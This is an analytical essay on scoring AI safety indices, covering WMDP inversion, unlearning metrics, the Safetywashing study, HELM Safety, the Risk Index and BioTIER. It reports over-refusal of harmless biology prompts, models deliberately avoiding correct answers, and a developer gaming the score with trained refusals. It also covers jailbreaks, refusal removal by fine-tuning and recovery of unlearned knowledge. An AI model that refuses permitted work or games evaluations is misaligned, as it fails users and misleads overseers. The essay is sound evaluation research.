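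Some scores don't fit a true-or-false "higher is better" label. LatticeFlow AI regards 25% accuracy, the result of random guessing, as ideal on its four-option questions. Its safety score is 1 at 25% accuracy and falls to 0 at either 0% or 100%. Higher is better for the safety score, but neither higher nor lower is consistently better for the underlying accuracy.

### Adding test entries with known behaviour

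Another check is to run imaginary models through the index and see where they rank. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge with an entry that labels every record unsafe. R-Judge's main metric is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records found). The imaginary model finds every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that really are unsafe, so

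F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, that gives 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The direction of the metric was correct, but it still gave a higher score to a model that could not distinguish them at all. Balanced accuracy gives the same entry 0.5, the chance level.

Three test entries are useful for an index that combines refusals with hazard knowledge. One guesses at random and never refuses, one refuses everything, and one answers every question correctly and never refuses. The table shows their totals when refusals and knowledge have equal weight and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The last column uses LatticeFlow AI's method of converting accuracy into a safety score.

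| Test entry | Refusal rate p | Accuracy h | Add: (p + h)/2 | Invert: (p + 1 − h)/2 | Average of p and a score that peaks at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answers everything correctly | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the model that answers everything correctly with the random guesser exposes a sign error. The two have the same refusal rate, but the first has a much higher hazard-knowledge score, h, so it should score lower for resistance to misuse. If the index adds h, that model instead scores 0.5 against the guesser's 0.125 and ties with the model that refuses everything. Comparing only the guesser and the model that refuses everything would not reveal the error, because the model that refuses everything ranks higher whether the index adds or inverts h.

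The last column shows a different problem. A model that refuses every question has 0% accuracy, so LatticeFlow AI's formula gives it a safety score of 0. The company penalises results far below chance because they suggest that a model has learned to avoid correct answers, which could give an attacker information. That reasoning applies to a model that keeps choosing wrong options, but not to one that refuses to answer. In LatticeFlow AI's own example, a single refusal scores 1, so a model could score 1 on every question and 0 on the whole test. Recording refusals separately from wrong answers would remove the contradiction.

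The same check on *Olmo 3*'s average shows how much an inverted score can reward refusals. With equal weights, a model that refused everything would average about 79 out of 100. It would score at or near 100 on WMDP and on six tests made up of harmful requests, 50 and 44 on two tests that also include harmless requests, and zero on a multiple-choice test of bias. Qwen 3 32B's published results average about 71. WMDP accounts for 7.6 points of the roughly 9-point difference, even though refusing every question gives no evidence of what a model knows.

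Real models can come close to this pattern on some tests. K2-V2 70B Instruct, another model in *Olmo 3*'s comparison, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts in a jailbreak test called WildJailbreak but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. *Olmo 3* averages the two figures, which lowers the model's score on that test to about 53.

### Checking the sign of each question

An analyst can also check how each question correlates with the rest of its test. Models that do well overall should usually do better on any particular question, so a negative correlation may mean that the answer key is wrong or the responses are coded backwards.

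Spagliardi and colleagues use a more detailed version of this idea called item response theory. They estimate the probability that a model gives a safe response to a question as

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's overall safety, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. They allow only positive values of a. This is reasonable for measuring safety, but it makes reversed questions harder to find. A question coded backwards would need a negative a, and since the method cannot produce one, the estimate would tend towards zero. The question would then look uninformative. To search for coding errors, an analyst should either allow negative values or calculate ordinary correlations.

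Neither method can find the error if someone codes the whole test backwards. The probability of an unsafe response is

1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(a((−θ) − (−b)))

Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout WMDP therefore changes the signs of θ and b but leaves every a unchanged. The model fits the data equally well, and the questions are still consistent with one another. The only visible difference is that the most knowledgeable AI models now appear to be the safest.

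Comparing WMDP questions with the index total would not solve this, because a correctly inverted score can correlate negatively with the rest of an index, as it does for the invented models A, B and C.

Correlations from a few models are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues initially found an apparent trade-off between one R-Judge measure and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower.

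The safest procedure is to score WMDP first as a knowledge test, with 1 for a correct answer, and compare each question only with the rest of WMDP. Each question should then correlate positively with the others. After correcting any mistakes, the index maker can set the direction of the whole score to suit the index's purpose.

A negative correlation between a question and the total score is a reason to read the question, but not enough to justify changing its coding. Spagliardi and colleagues had results from 29 models on 1,273 WMDP biology questions. With 29 models, a question unrelated to the total score has about a 1 in 40 chance of a correlation below −0.37. If every question were unrelated, about 32 would fall below that threshold by chance.

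## The case for inverting the score

Supporters of inversion point out that a jailbreak can get past a model's refusals, and that anyone who obtains its weights can train the refusals away. Neither method can extract dangerous knowledge that the model never had or has really lost. Supporters therefore argue that reducing a model's hazardous knowledge makes it safer however well it refuses, so an index should replace h with 1 − h.

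Li and colleagues made this argument when they released WMDP, writing that unlearned models have "higher inherent safety" because even a jailbroken one lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. They tested this on Yi-34B, an open-weight model, with one biosecurity and one cybersecurity question, reworded so that the original model refused to answer. An automated jailbreak search extracted both answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. The result is consistent with the argument, though the test covered only two questions.

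Inverting the score also assumes that a model with a lower WMDP score has less of the knowledge that is actually dangerous. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public score as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge, at least for those two models.

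A plain 1 − h does not account for the harm that unlearning can do to a model's useful knowledge and general ability. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Their method also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. They suggested giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original.

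### Why open-weight models strengthen the case

A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, monitor use and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a model whose weights people have downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections against tampering in several hundred steps of further training or fewer.

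An attacker who removes all the safeguards changes the ranking in the invented example, where risk is h(1 − p). Removing them sets p to 0, which leaves a risk of h. Model A's risk rises from 0.085 to 0.85 and C's from 0.12 to 0.30. The models are then in the same order as under 1 − h alone, because A's excellent refusals no longer reduce its risk.

An attacker can also try to teach a model what it lacks. Li and colleagues saw this as a problem for open-weight models and proposed unlearning mainly for closed ones, whose owners control access. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a defense that would still work after an open release. They removed documents that mentioned at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered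 models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests, and their knowledge of dangerous biology stayed low during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. This made them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

O'Brien and colleagues used small models and trained them only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A frontier model might work out more of the filtered-out material from ordinary biology.

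The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool supplied. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied documents. A low WMDP score therefore shows only what a model can recall unaided, which is a smaller part of what an agent with web access can do.

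A model with a low score may also still have the knowledge in its weights. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned models' internal states and recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) points out that later researchers have often recovered unlearned knowledge with a little targeted retraining. Two models can both score 27% on WMDP, one because it never saw the material and the other because training has only suppressed it, and inverting the score gives them equal credit. To tell them apart, a tester has to try to recover the knowledge from each model first, then invert the accuracy measured afterward.

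### How unlearning papers combine forgetting with general ability

Inversion is least controversial when the score is used to judge unlearning, which aims to lower WMDP accuracy while preserving general knowledge, usually measured by MMLU. Researchers need both figures because it is easy to lower WMDP accuracy by damaging the whole model.

Some recent papers report hazardous knowledge and general knowledge separately. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) lists WMDP and MMLU accuracy side by side. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into one forgetting score but evaluates MMLU separately. *EvoMU* (2026) inverts the biology score, using 1 minus accuracy as its forgetting score, and reports MMLU accuracy separately.

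Others produce a single number:

- *DUET* (2026) adds the fall in WMDP accuracy to the change in MMLU accuracy.
- *Cascade* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of a forgetting score F and a utility score U, 2FU/(F + U). It does this for a test with other material to forget, and reports WMDP accuracy by itself.
- Atil and colleagues measure both accuracies from the chance floor, invert the WMDP one and multiply the results. They call the product S-Unlearning.

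The table applies these formulas to Li and colleagues' first published results for Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. CUT is their own method, and the other three are earlier. WMDP accuracy is the mean of the biology and cybersecurity accuracies. The harmonic mean uses 1 − h for forgetting and MMLU accuracy for utility.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | 1 − h alone | Fall in WMDP plus change in MMLU, in points | Harmonic mean | Product, from the chance floor |
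|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 54.2% | 58.5% | 0.46 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| LLMU | 48.9% | 45.2% | 0.51 | −8.0 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| SSD | 44.6% | 41.5% | 0.55 | −7.4 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| SCRUB | 41.8% | 53.7% | 0.58 | +7.6 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| CUT | 27.1% | 57.0% | 0.73 | +25.6 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

With 1 − h alone, every method looks better than the unmodified model. LLMU and SSD fall below it on the three combined scores because they removed more general knowledge than dangerous knowledge. LLMU also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 7.33 to 1.00, so the combined scores are more accurate.

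The formulas differ more when a method destroys the model. Suppose Zephyr-7B fell to 25% on everything. Its biology accuracy would drop by 40.5 points and its MMLU accuracy by 33.5, so a sum based on biology alone would give the ruined model +7 and rank it above the original. The harmonic mean would give it 0.375, against 0.43 for the original, and the product would give it exactly zero. *Cascade* incorrectly describes the harmonic mean as never exceeding the smaller of its two scores, which is 0.25 here. The actual limit is twice the smaller score.

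Such collapses happen. Atil and colleagues' method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.29 to 0.00, and an earlier method, Adaptive RMU, scored 0.00 on Mistral 7B. Without a collapse, a model could score that low only by answering almost every WMDP question correctly. On Mistral 7B, however, Atil and colleagues' method raised the score from 0.28 to 0.43.

S-Unlearning works for comparing versions of one model, but it would be a strange way to rank different models. If a model has the same accuracy k on WMDP and MMLU, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, its S-Unlearning score is k(1 − k). This peaks at k = 0.5, or 62.5% raw accuracy. A model with 40% on both tests would score 0.16, and one with 90% on both would score 0.12. Multiplying by general ability keeps the very weakest models from scoring highest, but middling models score highest instead.

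None of these formulas measures whether the forgetting lasts. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for models that handle images as well as text, includes this measure in its overall score by testing forgetting again after compression, targeted retraining and probing of the model's internal states. It also picks the best version of each model using some of the same data that it reports, so it warns that the results may be optimistic.

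### The *Safetywashing* study

The best-known use of inverted WMDP scores outside unlearning is in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure safety. The researchers, most of whom had also worked on WMDP, worried that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. If a benchmark's scores rise whenever models get bigger, a company can improve its "safety" record by training a bigger model.

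The study used 26 open-weight chat models, ranging from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, to Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B and Falcon 180B. It separately analyzed 27 base models, which have not had chat training.

First, they gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU, school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They converted the results to z-scores and took the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score, 4.85, and Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat had the lowest, −7.56.

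Second, they inverted attack success rates and WMDP accuracy so that a higher score on every safety metric meant greater safety.

Third, they calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety score. This measures how closely two rankings agree, from 100% when they are identical to −100% when one is the reverse of the other. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests, correlate at 81.5%.

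"Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 82.2% with general ability, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had one of 81.2%. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations between −28.4% and −42.8%.

The inverted WMDP scores had some of the largest negative correlations. The table also shows what the capability figures would be without inversion.

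| WMDP subject | Capability, inverted (as published) | Capability, not inverted | Training compute, inverted (as published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | −87.5% | +87.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemical security | −81.1% | +81.1% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | +86.0% | −85.7% |

The third column is exact because replacing h with 1 − h reverses the rank order, which changes only the sign of a Spearman correlation. The correlations were even stronger for the base models, with −90.6% for WMDP as a whole.

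### What the sign does to the conclusion

Ren and colleagues concluded that tests of weapons knowledge are generally "not prone to safetywashing". If they had not inverted the scores, their own criteria would have led them to the opposite conclusion, because WMDP would have had correlations of 81% to 88%. These are similar to those of ETHICS and higher than the 77.7% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they called highly liable to safetywashing.

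The sign suits the question the study was designed to answer. A developer who trains a larger model in the ordinary way will usually raise its WMDP accuracy. An index that adds that accuracy will then report a higher safety total for no good reason, while one that inverts it will report a lower total. The study therefore gives a strong argument against adding the score, and setting the direction from the test's purpose before looking at any correlation was a sound decision.

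The correlation of −87.5% does not show that inverted WMDP measures something distinct from general ability, because it is as far from zero as +87.5%. Squaring it gives about 0.77, so capability rank accounts for roughly 77% of the variation in the models' biosecurity ranks. Ren and colleagues test only for high positive correlations, and they even describe a correlation of −66.8% for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as low. They also recommend that benchmark designers look for safety properties that are uncorrelated with capability, but inverted WMDP scores are strongly correlated with it.

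Supporters of inversion can reply that the correlation comes from models whose dangerous knowledge nobody had tried to reduce, and that it need not hold for others. Unlearning cut Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. O'Brien and colleagues also separated dangerous knowledge from general ability by filtering the training data. The high correlation among ordinary models may just mean that few developers have tried these methods. If so, an inverted score would give them a reason to try.

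### Newer evidence

The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 models, including newer and closed ones, on 56 benchmarks. It put WMDP in a group called "unsafe behavior" with a test of sycophancy and a test of tendencies such as power-seeking. Model rankings on some of the tests in this group correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with each other. The paper's main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

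For each pair of benchmarks, they also tested whether one underlying ability could predict the models' individual answers as well as two separate abilities could. The method cannot represent an inverse relationship, so they first reversed the unsafe-behavior scores to make them rise with capability. Using two abilities then improved the predictions by only 0.016, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, compared with 0.012 for pairs of capability tests. On this evidence, the group has little to do with safety as distinct from ability. The figures cover three different tests, though, so they support the 2024 result for WMDP but do not exactly reproduce it.

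Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of a benchmark's correlations when they ask whether it is mislabeled, because they want to know whether two tests measure different things. Ren and colleagues keep the sign because they want to know whether a developer could inflate a score. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to different descriptions of the same test.

Measures of behavior seem less closely tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to act unsafely, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general quality. Averaging a score like this with inverted WMDP combines a number that has little to do with capability and one that mostly reflects a lack of it.

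### Does inversion reward weak models?

The most common objection to inversion is that it can reward models for being less capable. Ranking the 26 chat models by inverted WMDP alone would have ordered them roughly from least to most capable. Models with half a billion parameters would have come near the top, although no safety work had put them there.

The best reply is that an index of misuse risk should measure danger, whatever its cause. A very small model is less useful to someone planning an attack, even if its developer did not keep it small for safety. Someone deciding which weights to release publicly has good reason to care about this.

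The reply works less well when readers take the ranking as a verdict on developers. Ren and colleagues were interested in what they call differential safety progress, meaning improvements in safety beyond what comes with general ability. For that purpose the relevant quantity is

r = h − ĥ(c)

where c is a model's capability and ĥ(c) is the hazard-knowledge score that ordinary models of that capability get. A negative r means that the model knows less dangerous material than expected. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for future studies of benchmarks.

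After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on biology, about 36 points below an unmodified model with nearly the same general knowledge, so its r would be around −36 points. A tiny model that scored 29% because it knew little about anything would have an r close to zero. Plain inversion gives the two models almost the same credit.

Adjusting the score for capability can rank a more dangerous model as safer. A frontier model that scores 80% on WMDP, when 90% is expected for its capability, would beat a tiny model that scores 29% when 29% is expected. Index makers who want to invert the score have to decide whether they are ranking models by danger or by developers' safety effort, which the adjusted score measures fairly.

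### Credit below the chance floor

Plain inversion gives a model that gets 15% on WMDP a score of 0.85 and a model that guesses 0.75, although the first model can't know less than one that knows nothing. Small differences around 25% are usually luck. On 1,000 questions, a guessing model's accuracy will fall between about 22.3% and 27.7% in 95% of runs, so two models that both guess could easily differ by three points.

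Accuracy far below 25% is unlikely to be luck, and it may be a bad sign, which is why LatticeFlow AI penalises it.

Supporters of inversion can handle both cases by changing the formula. Atil and colleagues measure accuracy from the chance floor and limit the result to between 0 and 1, so that nothing below 25% earns extra credit. This corrects for scores that fall below chance by luck, but it still gives full marks to a model that avoids right answers. *Open-MMUnlearning* also lowers the score for below-chance results when it scores attacks that try to detect leftover knowledge. Like LatticeFlow AI's safety score, the result peaks at chance, because an attacker can reverse an answer that is always wrong.

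### Refusals that look like ignorance

The limit at the chance floor doesn't help with refusals, which still earn credit as ignorance if the tester marks them as wrong answers.

This was a minor problem in early results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that refusal rates on WMDP's chemistry questions were "vanishingly small". Because the questions seemed too harmless to trigger a refusal, the paper used them to estimate what models with safeguards would know if the safeguards were removed.

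Desai and colleagues gave a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 WMDP questions and marked each of its 666 refusals as wrong, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 33.4%. If it had answered 90% of the other questions correctly, it would have scored about 30%, close to Yi-34B's 30.9% on biology after unlearning. Inverting the scores would then give a knowledgeable model about the same result as one that had lost its knowledge.

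This also weakens the claim that inverted WMDP is hard to game. A developer could raise the score by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a weapons quiz. Ren and colleagues probably avoided the problem, because they chose open-weight models and ran most tests with software that can compare the probabilities of the possible answers.

The case for inversion rests on the difference between knowledge that a model lacks and knowledge that a jailbreak can reach. A refusal withholds knowledge of the second kind, so this reasoning doesn't justify giving it credit, though a supporter might argue that it deserves credit because the user doesn't get the information. Crediting refusals would also count the same behavior twice in an index that already includes a refusal rate.

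A better reply is to measure knowledge in a way that refusals cannot affect, by taking the answer letter with the highest probability under the model, as Li and colleagues did. This requires the model's probabilities, which Ren and colleagues found difficult to get for closed models. A developer with full access could instead test a version of the model without refusal training.

Outside testers who can do neither should at least count refusals separately. Excluding refusals from the accuracy calculation could bias the result, because a model may refuse the questions it knows most about. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 got x of the 1,000 questions right, it could have scored anywhere from x to x + 666 had it refused none. That range is too wide for the score to be inverted and used in a ranking.

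## The case for leaving knowledge out and scoring only safeguards

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Outside testers can see how such a model responds but often can't tell what knowledge it contains. Supporters of omission point out that users, too, see only the responses. Someone who asks how to grow a pathogen gets either an answer or a refusal, and knowledge that never reaches the user can't help with an attack. These supporters conclude that an index should score only how the model responds.

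They also argue that legitimate biology needs much of the same knowledge. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives the example of vaccine production, whose methods can also produce dangerous viruses. An index that inverts hazard-knowledge scores penalizes a model for knowledge of these methods, even if its developer shares the details only with verified scientists.

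Scale Labs makes a similar distinction on its page for FORTRESS, a test of safeguards on national-security topics. It describes WMDP and VCT as measures of what a model can do with dual-use knowledge, and FORTRESS as a measure of how well safeguards withstand misuse. It adds that safety tests rarely check whether stronger safeguards also make a model refuse harmless requests. An index that scores only safeguards has to measure both resistance to misuse and refusal of harmless requests.

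### HELM Safety

Stanford's safety leaderboard is an established example of omission. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, launched it in November 2024 with 24 models and five benchmarks:

- HarmBench has 321 harmful requests, on subjects ranging from harassment to chemical weapons.
- SimpleSafetyTests has the 100 blunt requests mentioned earlier.
- AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attempts by testers to get harmful answers from a model.
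- XSTest has 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.
- BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on social stereotypes.

BBQ's score is the share of correct answers. On the other four benchmarks, two language models rate how harmless each response is, and HELM averages their ratings. All five scores run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. The total is their unweighted mean, so each benchmark counts for a fifth, whatever its size.

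None of the five benchmarks measures what a model knows about weapons. A model gets no points on HarmBench for knowing how to make a chemical weapon, although ignorance might raise its score slightly if the judges rate a useless answer as harmless.

Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists 81 models in version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard. Stanford AIMS marks both HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models well. HELM also sends HarmBench requests as written, while the original benchmark wraps them in 16 kinds of attack.

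Testing models only with direct requests can rank them in the wrong order. When Kaiyom and colleagues added machine-generated jailbreak text to HarmBench, the scores of nine models fell by about 26% on average. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 0.91 to 0.63 and GPT-4o mini from 0.85 to 0.77, which reversed their order. A newer index, presented in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), combines four public tests with one of the company's own that uses common jailbreak techniques. The index's stated aim is to measure how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

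Leaving out hazard knowledge doesn't remove every problem with accuracy scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes HELM results retrieved on May 31. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total of 0.87 is the mean of four benchmarks and omits its BBQ score of 0.00. Counting the zero would lower the total to 0.70. The zero probably means that the software failed to read the model's answers, since guessing among BBQ's three options would score about 0.33 and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

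Excluding the zero was therefore reasonable, but Mistral Large 3's BBQ score of 0.14 was also well below chance and stayed in its average. Without that score, Mistral's total would rise from 0.67 to about 0.81, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What the Risk Index scores

The Center for AI Safety launched its Risk Index in November 2025. As Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, the index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower is safer:

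- the refusal set of VCT, the virology troubleshooting test
- Agent Red Teaming, which measures how easily attackers can make AI agents misbehave
- miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, which measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy
- MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure
- Machiavelli, which measures deception in text-based games
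- TextQuests Harm, which measures needless harm in text-based adventure games

The newsletter describes the VCT set as a measure of a model's "usefulness" at answering dual-use biology questions, which sounds like a score for hazardous knowledge. The Future of Life Institute describes it as how often models refuse questions that experts say they should refuse. Neither description fits the scores the institute copied from the dashboard on May 15, 2026.

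They can't be accuracies, because Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both have 100, an implausible result on a test as hard as VCT. They can't be refusal rates either. Claude Opus 4.7's published total is

(44.5 + 42.3 + 28.1 + 17.1 + 56.0 + 20.8) / 6 = 34.8

where 42.3 is the VCT figure. It enters the average without being reversed. If it were a refusal rate, refusing more hazardous questions would make a model look more dangerous, and Mistral Large 3 would be refusing all of them. On BioTIER, Mistral's models refused only about one hazardous request in ten.

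The figure must therefore be the share of these questions that a model does *not* refuse. It measures a safeguard on a scale where lower is safer, and its sign is correct. Like HELM Safety, the Risk Index leaves out hazard knowledge, although one of its tests draws its questions from a knowledge benchmark.

The misleading label could still cause a sign error when someone reuses the data. Anyone who mistook the VCT figures for refusal rates and subtracted them from 100 would put GPT-5.5 first instead of Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 would fall from third to seventh among the eight models below.

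At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, although it led the same dashboard's capability rankings. The index still used the same six tests in May 2026. The table gives the institute's figures for one model from each of eight companies rather than the full ranking. Several of these companies have since released newer models.

| Model | Risk Index, lower is safer | VCT refusal set: share not refused | HELM Safety, higher is safer |
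|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 42.3% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 84.0% | 0.97 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 43.9% | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 98.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | 56.3 | 99.5% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 99.5% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.3 | 100% | 0.67 |

Qwen's position is uncertain because its total averages only five tests, without an Agent Red Teaming score. Any score above 64.5 on that test would have put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five of the seven models with a score were above 64.5.

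Qwen also has the highest HELM Safety score in the table, yet it refused almost none of the virology questions that experts thought it should refuse. Both indices omit hazard knowledge and score behavior, but they test different behavior. If hosted access is the reason for leaving knowledge out, the index needs to test refusals on the subjects where that knowledge is dangerous, and HELM Safety does little of this. In the Risk Index, virology has a sixth of the weight, so if a model went from refusing every virology question in the set to refusing none, its risk score would rise by 16.7 points.

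### Scoring refusals and permitted answers together

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what the argument requires. It divides its 542 prompts into three sets according to who should get an answer. Models should refuse to answer the 249 most dangerous prompts for any general user. These include requests for help getting around the screening of DNA orders. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which models should discuss only with verified scientists. The last 144 are harmless, and models should answer them for everyone, though many are deliberately close to the boundary, such as basic questions about virology or the history of bioweapons.

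They gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Refusal rates on the first two sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%.

Marshall and colleagues report the share of hazardous requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered separately. A plain average of the two would give Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 86. Grok 4.20 refused only 80.2% of the hazardous requests but answered more of the harmless ones, so it would score 88 or 89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best refusal rate, yet it would rank below Grok 4.20, which let through over five times as many hazardous requests. Whether that ranking is reasonable depends on how much harm comes from wrongly refusing a student compared with wrongly answering an attacker, and a plain average gives a percentage point on either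 rate the same weight.

Ranking models by refusals alone is no better. Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic argue in *RefusalBench* that it misranks models on biological research prompts. Their test has 47 groups of three prompts. The prompts in each group have the same framing but differ in risk (benign, borderline and dual-use), so the test can show whether a model is responding to the danger of a request or just to its wording.

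A high average can also hide a gap in one subject. In BioTIER, a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered instead of refusing. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety.

The results also support the claim that users meet a service whose behavior can change separately from the model's knowledge. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, 2026, weeks after the first run:

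| Model | Hazardous requests refused, first run | July run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from last to second. Almost all of its refusals in July came from filters in Google's API, whereas none had before, and it still answered nearly all the harmless prompts. A hazard-knowledge score need not have changed, so an index built on one might not have shown this improvement. However, safeguard scores go out of date quickly, so if an index mixes results from different months, differences between models may partly reflect when they were tested.

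### Equal safeguards, unequal knowledge

Leaving knowledge out gives two models the same score if their safeguards are equally good, even if one has far more hazardous knowledge. Suppose two hosted models each refuse 80% of hazardous requests, but one scores 85% on a hazard-knowledge test and the other scores 30%. Both answer the other fifth of the requests, but the first model's answers are more likely to be right. Among real models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 2026, both refused less than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous requests, so a refusal score puts them in the same range even though DeepSeek V4 Pro is much more capable.

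BioTIER counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, whether or not it is correct. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an upper bound on access to information. It doesn't show how much the answers would help someone.

The hosted-access argument is incomplete because current safeguards sometimes fail. If they never did, a user could get nothing dangerous from either model. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed a 6.2% chance that a jailbreak attempt for biological weapons would succeed on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be lower, because some attacks may fail every time, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures. A persistent user may therefore extract some of the model's dangerous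 knowledge, so the amount it has still matters.

Supporters can reply that better safeguards reduce this problem, and that an index should reward developers for building them. But leaving knowledge scores out of the index gives little reward for another measure. Marshall and colleagues, who made BioTIER, recommend that developers remove the most dangerous material from training data as well as refuse requests for it. Removing it would not necessarily improve a model's BioTIER score. The graders would count a reply with general background as a refusal, but they would count a confidently made-up protocol as a dangerous answer, even if it were useless.

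### Weights outside the developer's control

An attacker who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so a test of the model's normal behavior reveals little about what that attacker would get from it.

The Future of Life Institute reports that GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 94% of AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that models should refuse, covering 314 kinds of risk. This was the highest rate among eight companies' models, ahead of GPT-5.5's 93%. The institute also reports that Z.ai releases the full weights of its frontier model, with no safeguards designed to resist tampering. The AIR-Bench result is useful to a business that runs the model unmodified, but it doesn't describe a copy that someone has retrained to comply with harmful requests.

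A theft would have the same effect on a closed model. The model's excellent refusal rate would still apply to the company's service but not to the stolen copy, and an index without a knowledge score would not show how much dangerous knowledge the thief had gained.

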